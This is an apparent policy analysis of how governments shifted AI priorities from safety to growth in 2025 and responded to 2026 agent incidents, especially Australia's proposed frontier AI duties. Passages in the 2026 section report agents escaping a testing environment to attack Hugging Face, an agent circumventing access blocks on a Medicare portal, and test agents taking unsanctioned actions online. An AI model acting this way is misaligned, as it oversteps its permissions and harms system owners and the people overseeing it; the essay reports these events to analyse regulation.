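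South Korea shows why enforcement needs to be checked separately from the text of a law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, centres on ten "high-impact" areas that include hiring, lending, health care and nuclear power. Because the act mainly looks at where AI is used, it is directed more at present harms than at the capabilities of the most powerful models. Yet OhmyNews reports that the authorities had received only a dozen or so requests to confirm whether a system counted as high-impact. The low number might mean that companies find the categories clear, or that many haven't begun to comply.

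China's framework of September 2026, which is guidance, covers loss of control at length, but the country's targeted rules deal with generative AI services, labels on AI-generated content and chatbots that imitate people. These subjects suggest that the binding rules are mainly about present harms and control of information, while much of the concern about catastrophe remains in guidance. That may change, because a government policy on AI agents issued in May names "operational loss of control" as a security risk, and officials have begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. If the final standard requires developers to prove that they can stop an agent, and regulators penalise those who can't, it will be better evidence that China prioritises this risk than another edition of the framework.

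## How priorities moved from safety to growth and security in 2025

Many observers of AI policy say that governments moved from safety to economic growth and national security in 2025, and they are mostly right. But by then "safety" covered several kinds of work, and some shrank much more than others.

### Four summits and a G7 statement

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments pledged to work together on the risks of frontier AI. The Seoul summit of May 2024 kept that emphasis. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, an analysis published by the law and security outlet Lawfare, Kraus (2025) dates the change to the Paris summit of February 2025. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, which ended with investment plans worth more than €100 billion. The United States and Britain refused to sign a closing statement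 on AI ethics, and US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". India called the next meeting, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

The summits' titles are weak evidence of a change in priorities, since Seoul had already dropped "safety" from its title but still discussed it. The early summits also produced few binding commitments. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the Bletchley Declaration's only binding commitment was to meet again. When later hosts gave safety lower priority, it lost leaders' attention, but few legal duties disappeared.

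The G7's texts are easier to compare, because the same governments have written about AI for years. In June, G7 leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity (G7, 2025) that doesn't contain the word "safety". "Safe" and "risks" appear once each, the first in the title of a 2024 plan and the second in a passage about developing countries that fear disruption and exclusion. The leaders worried about the strain that AI puts on power grids, but they didn't mention deepfake fraud or AI-assisted pathogens. Two years earlier, the G7's Hiroshima process had produced a voluntary code for developers that included testing for biological threats and for models that copy themselves. The 2025 statement presents the process mainly as a way to make small businesses and their customers trust AI enough to use it.

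A word count can exaggerate the change. The statement still promises "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI" and respect for privacy, and a text about prosperity will naturally focus on growth. Kraus also says the G7's position has come full circle. The group's statements from 2016 to 2018 were largely enthusiastic about AI, with some attention to bias, liability and misuse, and concern about risk rose sharply only after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Over that longer period, 2023 looks unusual.

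### The US order and the Action Plan

On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (National Law Review, *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*, 2025). The revocation matters more than a summit communiqué because an executive order directs what US agencies must do. Biden's order had addressed bias, fraud and job losses, and had told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests.

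Three days later Trump signed a replacement. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Three senior officials had to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. Some of the earlier work could therefore survive if officials didn't consider it an obstacle. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memos on how federal agencies use and buy AI.

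The AI Action Plan followed in July. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, lists its three parts as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The innovation part is the longest, with 15 subsections, and begins with a government-wide search for regulations to revise or repeal. The plan's opening aim is for America to have "the most powerful AI systems in the world", according to the copy in the policy archive AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

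Yet the plan also contains a good deal on catastrophic misuse. Its introduction, reproduced by the think tank CNAS (2025), calls for officials to stop malicious actors from stealing or misusing advanced AI and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks". The law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* lists biosecurity, deepfakes and weaknesses in critical infrastructure among the subjects that CAISI and the security agencies might evaluate. Baker Botts' summary, *President Releases America's AI Action Plan*, also describes an enforceable requirement for federally funded research institutions to use robust screening when they order synthetic DNA, which suggests that the government had not lost all interest in catastrophic risk.

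### Two institutes with new names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would continue to study cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, and it gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

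Ministers denied that this was a change of direction. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, promised that AISI's work "won't change", and Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on". But Kraus points out that the institute had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. Perhaps it had never done much of that work, in which case ministers abandoned the pledge but ended little actual research.

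The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its evaluations, which were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, and to guard against other governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

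| Risk | AISI from February 2025 | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Excluded, and left to other parts of the department | Not named |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Kept, with a new team | Not named |
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Kept | Named as the focus of evaluations |
| Loss of control | Mentioned by Kyle and included in research grants | Not named |
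| Foreign AI systems | Tested along with other models | A separate task, including the search for hidden backdoors |

Observers disagreed about how much the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute mattered. MacKenzie's post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, included a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

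CAISI's list of tasks partly supports both. The centre continued testing, but it now also had to serve as industry's main contact in government and defend American companies against foreign rules. Those duties could make it awkward to publish a damaging result about an American model.

### Which harms lost most

Bias most clearly lost priority. AISI excluded it, and the Action Plan recommended deleting diversity, misinformation and climate change from the Commerce Department's widely used guide to managing AI risks. Kraus attributes this to a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, accused a non-profit in April 2025 of promoting safety standards aligned with Biden-era "censorship around race and gender". In Britain, Kyle wrote to a parliamentary committee that his department was instead handling bias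 through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance. Neither replaces a laboratory with access to frontier models before release.

But present harms did not all lose out to catastrophic ones, since AISI assigned more staff to fraud and child sexual abuse. The Center for AI Policy noticed that the subjects left in AISI's remit all have a clear perpetrator. Safety covers accidents and faults, whereas security usually implies an attacker. A hiring system that marks down women's applications may have no attacker, so it fits less easily under security than voice-cloning fraud does.

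By the same logic, a focus on security would also exclude a model that malfunctions or escapes control, because there is no attacker. The Center for AI Policy warned of this on the day of the renaming and compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about the pilot while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. This fear proved largely unfounded in Britain. In his letter ten days later, Kyle said the country couldn't afford to ignore risks from the models themselves. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes AISI's first grant programme under its new name, which offered up to £200,000 for research on subjects including human oversight and control of highly capable systems.

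The warning fits the United States better. Officials can demonstrate that a model helps with a cyberattack, but they may be unable to demonstrate loss of control until it has happened. CAISI's focus on "demonstrable risks" therefore gives it a reason to put loss of control last, although its remit introduces the risks it lists with "such as" and so does not rule out others.

Legal duties weakened more evenly across present harms and catastrophic risks. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the basis for compulsory reporting on frontier models along with protections against present harms. In the first half of 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. The directive had never become law, but its withdrawal removed a reason for companies to be careful with any kind of AI system.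 Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the rollout of the EU's AI Act, while Britain kept delaying its own AI bill. NATO published a plan to bring new technologies into use within 24 months, in which it accepted "some acquisition and procedural risks" as part of rapid adoption.

Binding protections against both present harms and catastrophic risks weakened, while government testing for catastrophic misuse largely continued. For harms without an attacker, especially bias, both binding protections and government testing weakened. This judgement is based on legal texts and the institutes' remits. Staff numbers for each subject would be better evidence, but neither institute's announcement gives them.

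### Why governments changed course

Kraus considers the Trump administration the chief cause of the shift. The Biden White House had led much of the earlier cooperation. The G7's code drew heavily on promises that companies had made to the Biden administration, which also introduced the first major United Nations resolution on AI, supported by 193 countries. Trump's officials regarded foreign digital rules as barriers to American companies and threatened tariffs in response to some of them. Kraus infers from the circumstances that allies trying to calm a trade dispute had good reason not to press Washington on AI safety, but doesn't cite any leaders who admitted this.

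US influence can't fully explain the shift, because France changed its position first. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them and asked for self-regulation instead. This was a year before Trump's election victory. France had also begun to plan its Action Summit and to question the liability directive before that election.

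France now had an AI company to protect. Mistral, a Paris start-up, raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been the country's digital minister and a founding member of President Emmanuel Macron's party. He warned that high compliance costs under the AI Act "could kill Mistral". Kraus sees this as part of a wider pressure from industry, including much richer companies.

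Competition with China added to the pressure, particularly after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model so capable that Nvidia, the American chipmaker, suffered record stock-market losses. Smaller democracies feared that caution would leave them even further behind the United States, which held about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing performance, and China, which held 15%.

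AI's benefits had become easier to see. OpenAI said its recurring revenue had passed $10 billion a year. Ukraine claimed that drones worth less than $250,000, partly guided by AI, had done $7 billion of damage to Russian military aircraft. The polling company Ipsos found that optimism about AI products rose by 10 percentage points in France and Germany and by 4 in the United States between 2022 and 2024, although other surveys still found considerable concern among Americans.

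The French case shows that a large European government could turn away from regulation without pressure from Trump, but it can't show how the Paris summit or the G7 statement would have turned out under a different American president. The proposed causes also overlap, since Mistral's backers argued against regulation by appealing to fear of foreign rivals, and visible profits made that argument more persuasive.

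### The case for the shift

Supporters of the shift seldom say that AI is harmless. One of their better arguments is that a legislature that waits can write rules to fit the technology as it actually develops. Kraus describes this argument, although he regards the retreat from safety as a gamble. For example, a law might require one round of tests for every large model before release, on the assumption that training ends before use begins. If future systems continue to learn while people use them, a model could pass the tests and acquire a dangerous ability a month later.

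They also argue that heavy regulation could harm people by delaying the benefits that faster development might bring, such as better medical care, safer cars and new scientific discoveries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* called the plan a "breath of fresh air" compared with Biden's order and the EU's AI Act. It argued that the plan took risks seriously but dealt with them through research, oversight and shared information, without "sweeping, reactive regulation".

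British ministers made a milder version of the case. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised that AI would help end a decade of slow growth. But he added that none of this was possible unless Britain reduced the risks. On this view, a government doesn't have to choose between security and growth, because growth depends on security.

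American politicians put more emphasis on rivalry with China. Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. Companies agreed. OpenAI told the White House that state regulations could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The companies may well have believed their arguments, but they would also have saved money if the government had done as they asked.

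### The race argument and its three assumptions

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the rivalry argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that each month gained adds more to national security than oversight could by reducing risk, so a country should win first and regulate later. Abiri accepts the goal of national security but asks whether deregulation would achieve it. It would do so only if the country's lead lasted, rules slowed developers enough to matter, and the gain from arriving first exceeded the dangers of a hasty release.

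Abiri relies mainly on Stanford University's *AI Index* to assess whether a lead in AI can last. In January 2024 the best American model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers. By February 2025 the gap was 1.7%, even though American companies had attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China, and the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. Rivals caught up because methods became cheaper, many developers published their models, and researchers took their knowledge with them when they changed jobs.

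Supporters reply that new data centres cost billions, that export controls deny rivals the best chips, and that customers rarely abandon a platform once it is part of their work. The figures are inconclusive because they stop in February 2025 and some of the tests were becoming too easy. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, but a test can't separate two models once both are close to the highest score they can be expected to reach. A lead of a few months could also be valuable if a country used it to repair its defences.

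Abiri draws on evidence from other industries to address whether rules slow developers down. Britain's financial regulator cut the average time to authorisation by 40% with a "sandbox" in which companies try out products under supervision. In the United States, median review times for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms gave the regulator fixed deadlines and more resources. Abiri also cites a review of 58 studies that found that strict but flexible environmental rules usually raise productivity.

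These cases show that well-run regulation is faster than badly run regulation, but not that it is faster than no regulation, which is the comparison that matters to someone who wants no AI rules. Abiri concedes that poor rules do harm and gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The act raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

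China provides evidence for both sides of the debate over regulation. It has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, although American opponents of regulation often suggest that Chinese companies develop AI without constraint. The search company Baidu reportedly had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while officials assessed it. That is a long delay if leads in AI last only months, as Abiri maintains. The Chinese government seems to have felt the same pressure as Washington, since its final rules left out the draft's licensing requirement.

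Abiri disputes the claim that removing AI safeguards makes a country more secure. If rivals soon obtain the same abilities, the country has gained a few months of advantage and kept the risks. It would be more exposed to cyberattacks and mass disinformation at first, then to biological weapons, and eventually to systems that nobody controls. When each country removes safeguards because it fears the others, all of them become less safe. Abiri calls this "mutually assured deregulation".

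The Action Plan's supporters can fairly reply that it provides for two of the safeguards Abiri lists as at stake, the screening of DNA orders and tests of dangerous models. Abiri's objection is stronger against the decisions that made safety work voluntary, because a developer is most likely to stop sharing its models when a competitor gets ahead.

Kraus answers the argument for waiting differently, noting that AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and no reliable way to verify that a country is keeping its promises. Governments might need years to build such institutions. They can postpone detailed rules for models that don't exist yet, but if they also postpone the institutions, those may not be ready when governments need them.

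### Whether "security" lowers older standards

Engineers had methods for deciding whether a dangerous technology was safe enough long before AI institutes existed. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) fear that talk of an AI arms race is displacing those methods. Both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry.

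They follow Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr separated the technical task of estimating a risk from the political task of deciding how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. Engineers must then show that a particular system in a particular setting stays within society's chosen limit. Under one widely used scale, a protective system at the strictest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

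Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers use the terms of safety engineering without its discipline. A "safety case" used to be a structured argument, with evidence, that a system was acceptably safe for a stated use. Some AI companies now use the term for general claims, such as that a model won't cause a large-scale catastrophe, without defining catastrophe or setting a numerical limit. Evaluations of a model's general capabilities have the same weakness, because they don't show whether the model is safe for a particular use. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular design for particular conditions.

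Vance's remarks in Paris illustrate their point. He said that the AI future would be won with reliable power plants, not hand-wringing about safety. But power plants are reliable largely because safety engineers spent decades worrying about how they might fail. Khlaaf and Myers West add that safety and security failures are often connected. If an army builds a commercial model into its targeting system, an attacker could breach the system's security by tampering with the model's training data, causing a lethal malfunction in which it selects the wrong target.

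This criticism isn't a defence of the policies governments abandoned in 2025. Khlaaf and Myers West consider much talk of existential risk speculative and blame "AI safety" organisations as well as AI companies for the lower standards. They also include AISI among the bodies that rely on broad capability tests. Abiri, by contrast, takes the danger of uncontrollable systems seriously and wants governments to keep evaluating models. Ministers convinced by both arguments would still have to decide how to assign their testers.

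A defender of the institutes could reply that nobody can state an acceptable failure rate for a general-purpose model, because people use it for thousands of things. Capability tests at least show governments when a model could help someone make a weapon. Khlaaf and Myers West allow that such tests can be useful if evaluators apply systematic safety thinking. A government could test models for dangerous abilities and separately require proof of reliability before anyone installs one in a weapon or a power station. But officials might treat a pass on the capability test as proof of reliability.

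### What continued through 2025

US states kept passing binding AI laws while the federal government withdrew from doing so. In 2025 it dropped the duties it had imposed on catastrophic risk. Kraus lists 18 new state laws in California, a Texas law on responsible AI governance and a Utah law on mental health chatbots. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it never became law. In September, California's Governor Newsom signed a bill on catastrophic risk that requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. He had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier.

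International work continued too, though most of it had no legal force. The International AI Safety Report, which Britain supports, continued to compile evidence about risks, and researchers meeting in Singapore agreed on priorities for safety research. The British and Canadian institutes signed a memorandum of understanding, several institutes tested models together, and Britain and China held their first dialogue on AI. International standards bodies kept drafting voluntary guidance, including methods for attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

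Kraus wrote in August 2025 that such examples were "increasingly the exception rather than the norm". That seems fair for leaders' statements and new international commitments, but less so for the technical institutions, which survived with their most security-related work intact. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute had moved into the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government. Its stated mission was to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", which could include accidents as well as attacks.

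## How the incidents of 2026 changed government priorities

In the summer of 2026, experimental AI agents broke into the systems of a company and a government, and ministers in several countries began talking about safety again. Australia proposed new laws, Britain spent more money, and the United States relied on voluntary promises.

### How an incident leads to a policy

A focusing event is a sudden, visible incident that pushes a problem up the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why such an incident rarely changes policy by itself. He described three largely independent "streams". In the first, officials come to see a condition as a problem that government should solve. In the second, specialists work out proposals, often years before there is demand for them. The third is politics, where elections, public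 mood and interest groups affect what leaders will support. When all three come together, a "policy window" opens and someone can attach a ready proposal to the problem. These windows soon close, so a government that starts drafting a proposal only after the incident may finish too late.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defined focusing events more narrowly, as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, with the harm falling on a particular place or community. The public and policymakers also learn of them at about the same time, so officials can't settle on their own account of the event before outside groups start pressing for change.

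The Exxon Valdez oil spill is a standard example. The US Congress had argued for more than a decade over proposals for who should pay for oil spills. The problem became urgent when the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act within 18 months.

Legal powers are stronger evidence of a government's priorities than spending, and spending is stronger evidence than public statements. A fair way to judge how much the AI incidents of 2026 changed each government's priorities is therefore to see which of these they changed.

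### The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents had escaped their testing environment during internal experiments, according to SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*. In August, the research organisation METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

An earlier break-in became public only in September. It affected a website where Services Australia, which administers the country's Medicare health insurance scheme, publishes statistics about the scheme. OpenAI had asked an experimental model, without the full safeguards of its public products, to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the model got around the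 site's access blocks, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed medical records.

The agent also visited three other government websites with health or crime statistics. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said it had used those sites only as a member of the public might, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). The premiers of Victoria and New South Wales, whose agencies run two of the sites, said those two sites were affected and investigations were continuing.

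| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal |
| August | OpenAI becomes aware of the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public government mailbox |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| 24 September | Australians learn of it from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese |
| 10 November | The government publishes 18 recommendations and proposes six duties for frontier AI companies |

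OpenAI took 12 weeks to tell the government, and Albanese complained to its chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. A duty to report incidents promptly would have shortened only part of it, because OpenAI didn't become aware of the incident until August, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the Guardian. A reporting rule therefore also needs a duty to monitor agents, so that companies notice incidents sooner. After OpenAI reported the incident, Services Australia took five more days to pass the message to the cyber security centre, a delay that no duty on AI companies would have prevented.

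The break-in only partly fits Birkland's definition. Officials knew about it for two weeks before the public did, and the direct harm was small. Albanese announced that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), and the information that the agent took without permission has since become public. The incident had political force because it suggested that greater harm was possible. An agent with a harmless task had broken into a government system without being told to, and the next system an agent broke into might hold more valuable information than statistics.

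Governments can cause such incidents too. The UK's AISI ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with several models. It found that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A law that required only AI companies to report incidents would not cover one like this.

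### Australia had already decided to legislate

Australian ministers had received a warning about frontier models a year earlier. In August 2025, 64 experts assessed five threats from general-purpose AI for the *AI Legislation Stress Test*, and the vast majority found current law inadequate for all five. Their top priority was models that give people dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They rated the consequences as "severe", which meant 200 to 1,000 deaths a year in Australia or A$2–20 billion in economic harm, and 42% thought that rating was too low. In a press release for the report, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (EIN Presswire, 2025), lead author Greg Sadler said that no regulator was dealing with these risks.

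Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk uses of AI and relied on existing privacy, consumer and workplace law. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that the plan also set up an Australian AI Safety Institute with A$30 million and no statutory powers. Some lawyers approved, including Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School, who thought it sensible to look for gaps in existing law first because AI's uses are so varied. But the AI ethicist Rebecca Johnson compared the approach to using road rules to regulate drones.

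On 15 July 2026, four weeks after the Medicare break-in and eight weeks before OpenAI reported it, Albanese announced that Australia would legislate AI standards after all. His office's announcement, *AI in Australia's interests*, said the law was expected in early 2027. The standards would cover large data centres and AI training. An Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet would help design them, including rules on energy and water and strong copyright protection for Australian creators, according to the department's *Office of AI*.

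The Medicare incident can't explain why Australia decided to legislate. It more plausibly explains what went into the law, because the July announcements centred on infrastructure and copyright, while by November ministers were promising safety duties for frontier companies. Some of those duties might have come without the incident. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), written in August, already listed national security, cyber security and deepfakes among the possible areas for law reform. In Kingdon's terms, the incident gave ministers a problem to attach to a bill they were already preparing and had political reasons to pass.

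### What the Rapid Review recommended

The prime minister's department led a "Rapid Review" of the incident with the country's cyber, intelligence and AI safety agencies. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It has not released the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The main published recommendations fall into seven groups.

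| Subject | What the government has accepted |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting | To consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents |
| Protection for people who report | To explore protections for disclosures about incidents and near misses |
| Criminal law | To consider penalties for extreme breaches of regulation, and an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model |
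| Government systems | To train staff, strengthen basic cyber defences and connect fewer systems to the internet |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | To consider what capacity it needs for research and evaluation |
| Crisis plans | To examine how AI could affect each hazard, and report by the end of 2026 |
| Industry | To encourage frontier companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia |

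A government that accepts a recommendation to "consider" mandatory reporting could still decide against it. The work on crisis plans is a firmer commitment because it has a deadline. So is a stocktake of government systems to find weaknesses that AI agents could exploit, which Home Affairs has ordered to be done by March 2027, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

### Six proposed duties

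Ministers went further than the review on the same day. They said they would legislate mandatory protections for all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia, and propose a new regulator with "significant penalties" to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists six duties:

1. Maintain security controls at every stage of a model's development and deployment.
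2. Identify and manage serious risks associated with the model.
3. Allow independent evaluation of the model.
4. Notify the Australian government rapidly of incidents.
5. Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks.
6. Respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

If Parliament passes these duties, frontier developers would face statutory requirements of a kind that neither Britain nor the US federal government now imposes. Most of the details that would make the duties effective are missing. Ministers haven't said whether the law will define a frontier company by the computing power behind its models, their abilities, its revenue or something else, and each test would catch different developers. They also haven't said which risks are "serious", what counts as an incident, how soon "rapidly" means, or whether penalties could reach individual directors. Further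 details should follow by the end of 2026, with a bill in 2027.

The duties might not have covered the Medicare break-in. The agent was an internal research model, so a law that applied only to released products would not have applied to it. The first duty includes development as well as deployment, which suggests that ministers want the law to cover internal models too. When reporters asked Albanese whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws, he didn't answer directly.

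Australia is only partly the "first mover" that Albanese called it, because California's 2025 law already requires safety frameworks and incident reports from the largest developers. An Australian law would add independent evaluation and a specialised national regulator. The technical work would go to the Australian AI Safety Institute, which may struggle to find staff. Prins Ralson, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked about the qualified people who would test models: "Where are those people in the plan?" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, in the society's publication Information Age).

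### Reporting or punishment

The proposed criminal offence would discourage companies from complying with the proposed reporting duty. A company would commit the offence if it developed a model that did harm and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to face criminal liability, because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". But a manager who might go to prison over an incident has a strong reason to keep quiet about it, especially when it happened inside a laboratory and the victim hasn't noticed.

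Australian cyber law already has "limited use" protections, which restrict how authorities may use what a company discloses about an incident. In its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, a parliamentary committee on AI recommended extending them to frontier companies. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that regulators couldn't use a company's compulsory report to penalise it, but could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found. This would protect honest reporting without giving immunity for the incident itself, but it depends on a regulator with enough skill to gather its own evidence from an AI company.

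The committee wants stricter evaluation than pre-release testing, with evaluators working inside AI laboratories and given "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. Because most frontier models are trained abroad, it suggests that overseas laboratories could meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then depend partly on institutes such as AISI and CAISI, which have no legal power to demand access to a model.

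Politicians dispute how independent the committee's advice was. The independent senator David Pocock complained that an adviser in the prime minister's office had marked up the committee's letter before the committee sent it to Albanese on 12 October. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that the Australian Associated Press saw the markings, which included several suggestions and the word "fine". The committee's Labor chair and Liberal co-chair insisted that they worked independently. Piper Alderman found that each of the six duties in the government's plan reflects a recommendation in the letter, which looks like a proposal waiting for its policy window. If the adviser influenced the letter, this match is weaker evidence that Parliament persuaded ministers.

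A prosecution over the Medicare break-in itself is unlikely. The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

### The US order of June 2026

Concern in Washington began with Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking that Anthropic showed to selected users in the spring, before any agent had broken into Hugging Face. The technology writer Tina Nguyen said that it "spooked the national security apparatus". She also attributed the White House's change of course to other countries starting to write their own rules, and to David Sacks, a venture capitalist and leading opponent of regulation, losing his post as President Trump's AI adviser in March. According to The Week's *AI: The White House’s policy pivot*, the *New York Times* reported that officials were considering a formal government review of new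 models before release. The commentator Mike Masnick thought this plan more "stringent and compliance-oriented" than President Biden's policy, which Trump had revoked.

The executive order that followed in June was milder. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* sets out the order's first deadlines. By 2 July, the Department of Homeland Security had to plan better cyber defences for federal systems and help hospitals, banks and utilities get the latest AI models. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software flaws. By 1 August, several agencies had to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release.

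The order imposed no requirements on developers and gave no role to CAISI. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had to take down its announcement of new testing agreements while the White House worked on the order. The White House said that many agencies were contributing and that the administration was working closely together.

The order still had practical value. If Treasury's clearinghouse helps a hospital fix a flaw before criminals find it, patients benefit whether or not the order uses the word "safety". But the order's measures dealt with what attackers might do with a model, and they offered little protection against an agent that attacks without instructions, as happened at Hugging Face a few weeks later.

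### Voluntary promises in September

The president didn't accept binding rules even after the Hugging Face attack, which had an American victim and involved one of the country's best-known companies. In September he rejected calls for restrictions, and on the 29th he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Neither the government nor a victim can sue a company for breaking it.

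In early October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). AI now had a senior official with direct access to the president, which may help agencies work together, but the appointment gave him no new legal power over AI companies. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests the White House still saw AI mainly as a security matter.

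Kingdon's three streams of problems, policies and politics were all active in Washington, but they hadn't converged. The attack had made the problem obvious, and Congress and several states had produced detailed proposals for testing and reporting, but the president didn't want to sign a law.

### The November midterms and public opinion

The midterm elections of 3 November changed the politics in Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

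The poll is good evidence that voters cared about AI, but much weaker evidence of what they wanted done. The question combined AI with data centres, so someone worried about electricity bills or a construction site near home would have given the same answer as someone worried about loss of control. A voter could also have chosen a candidate for supporting data centres. Albanese nevertheless read the result as support for his own approach, and said that AI companies without "social licence", or public acceptance, would lack community support. In Australia too, public unease extends to the power data centres use and the use of artists' work to train AI.

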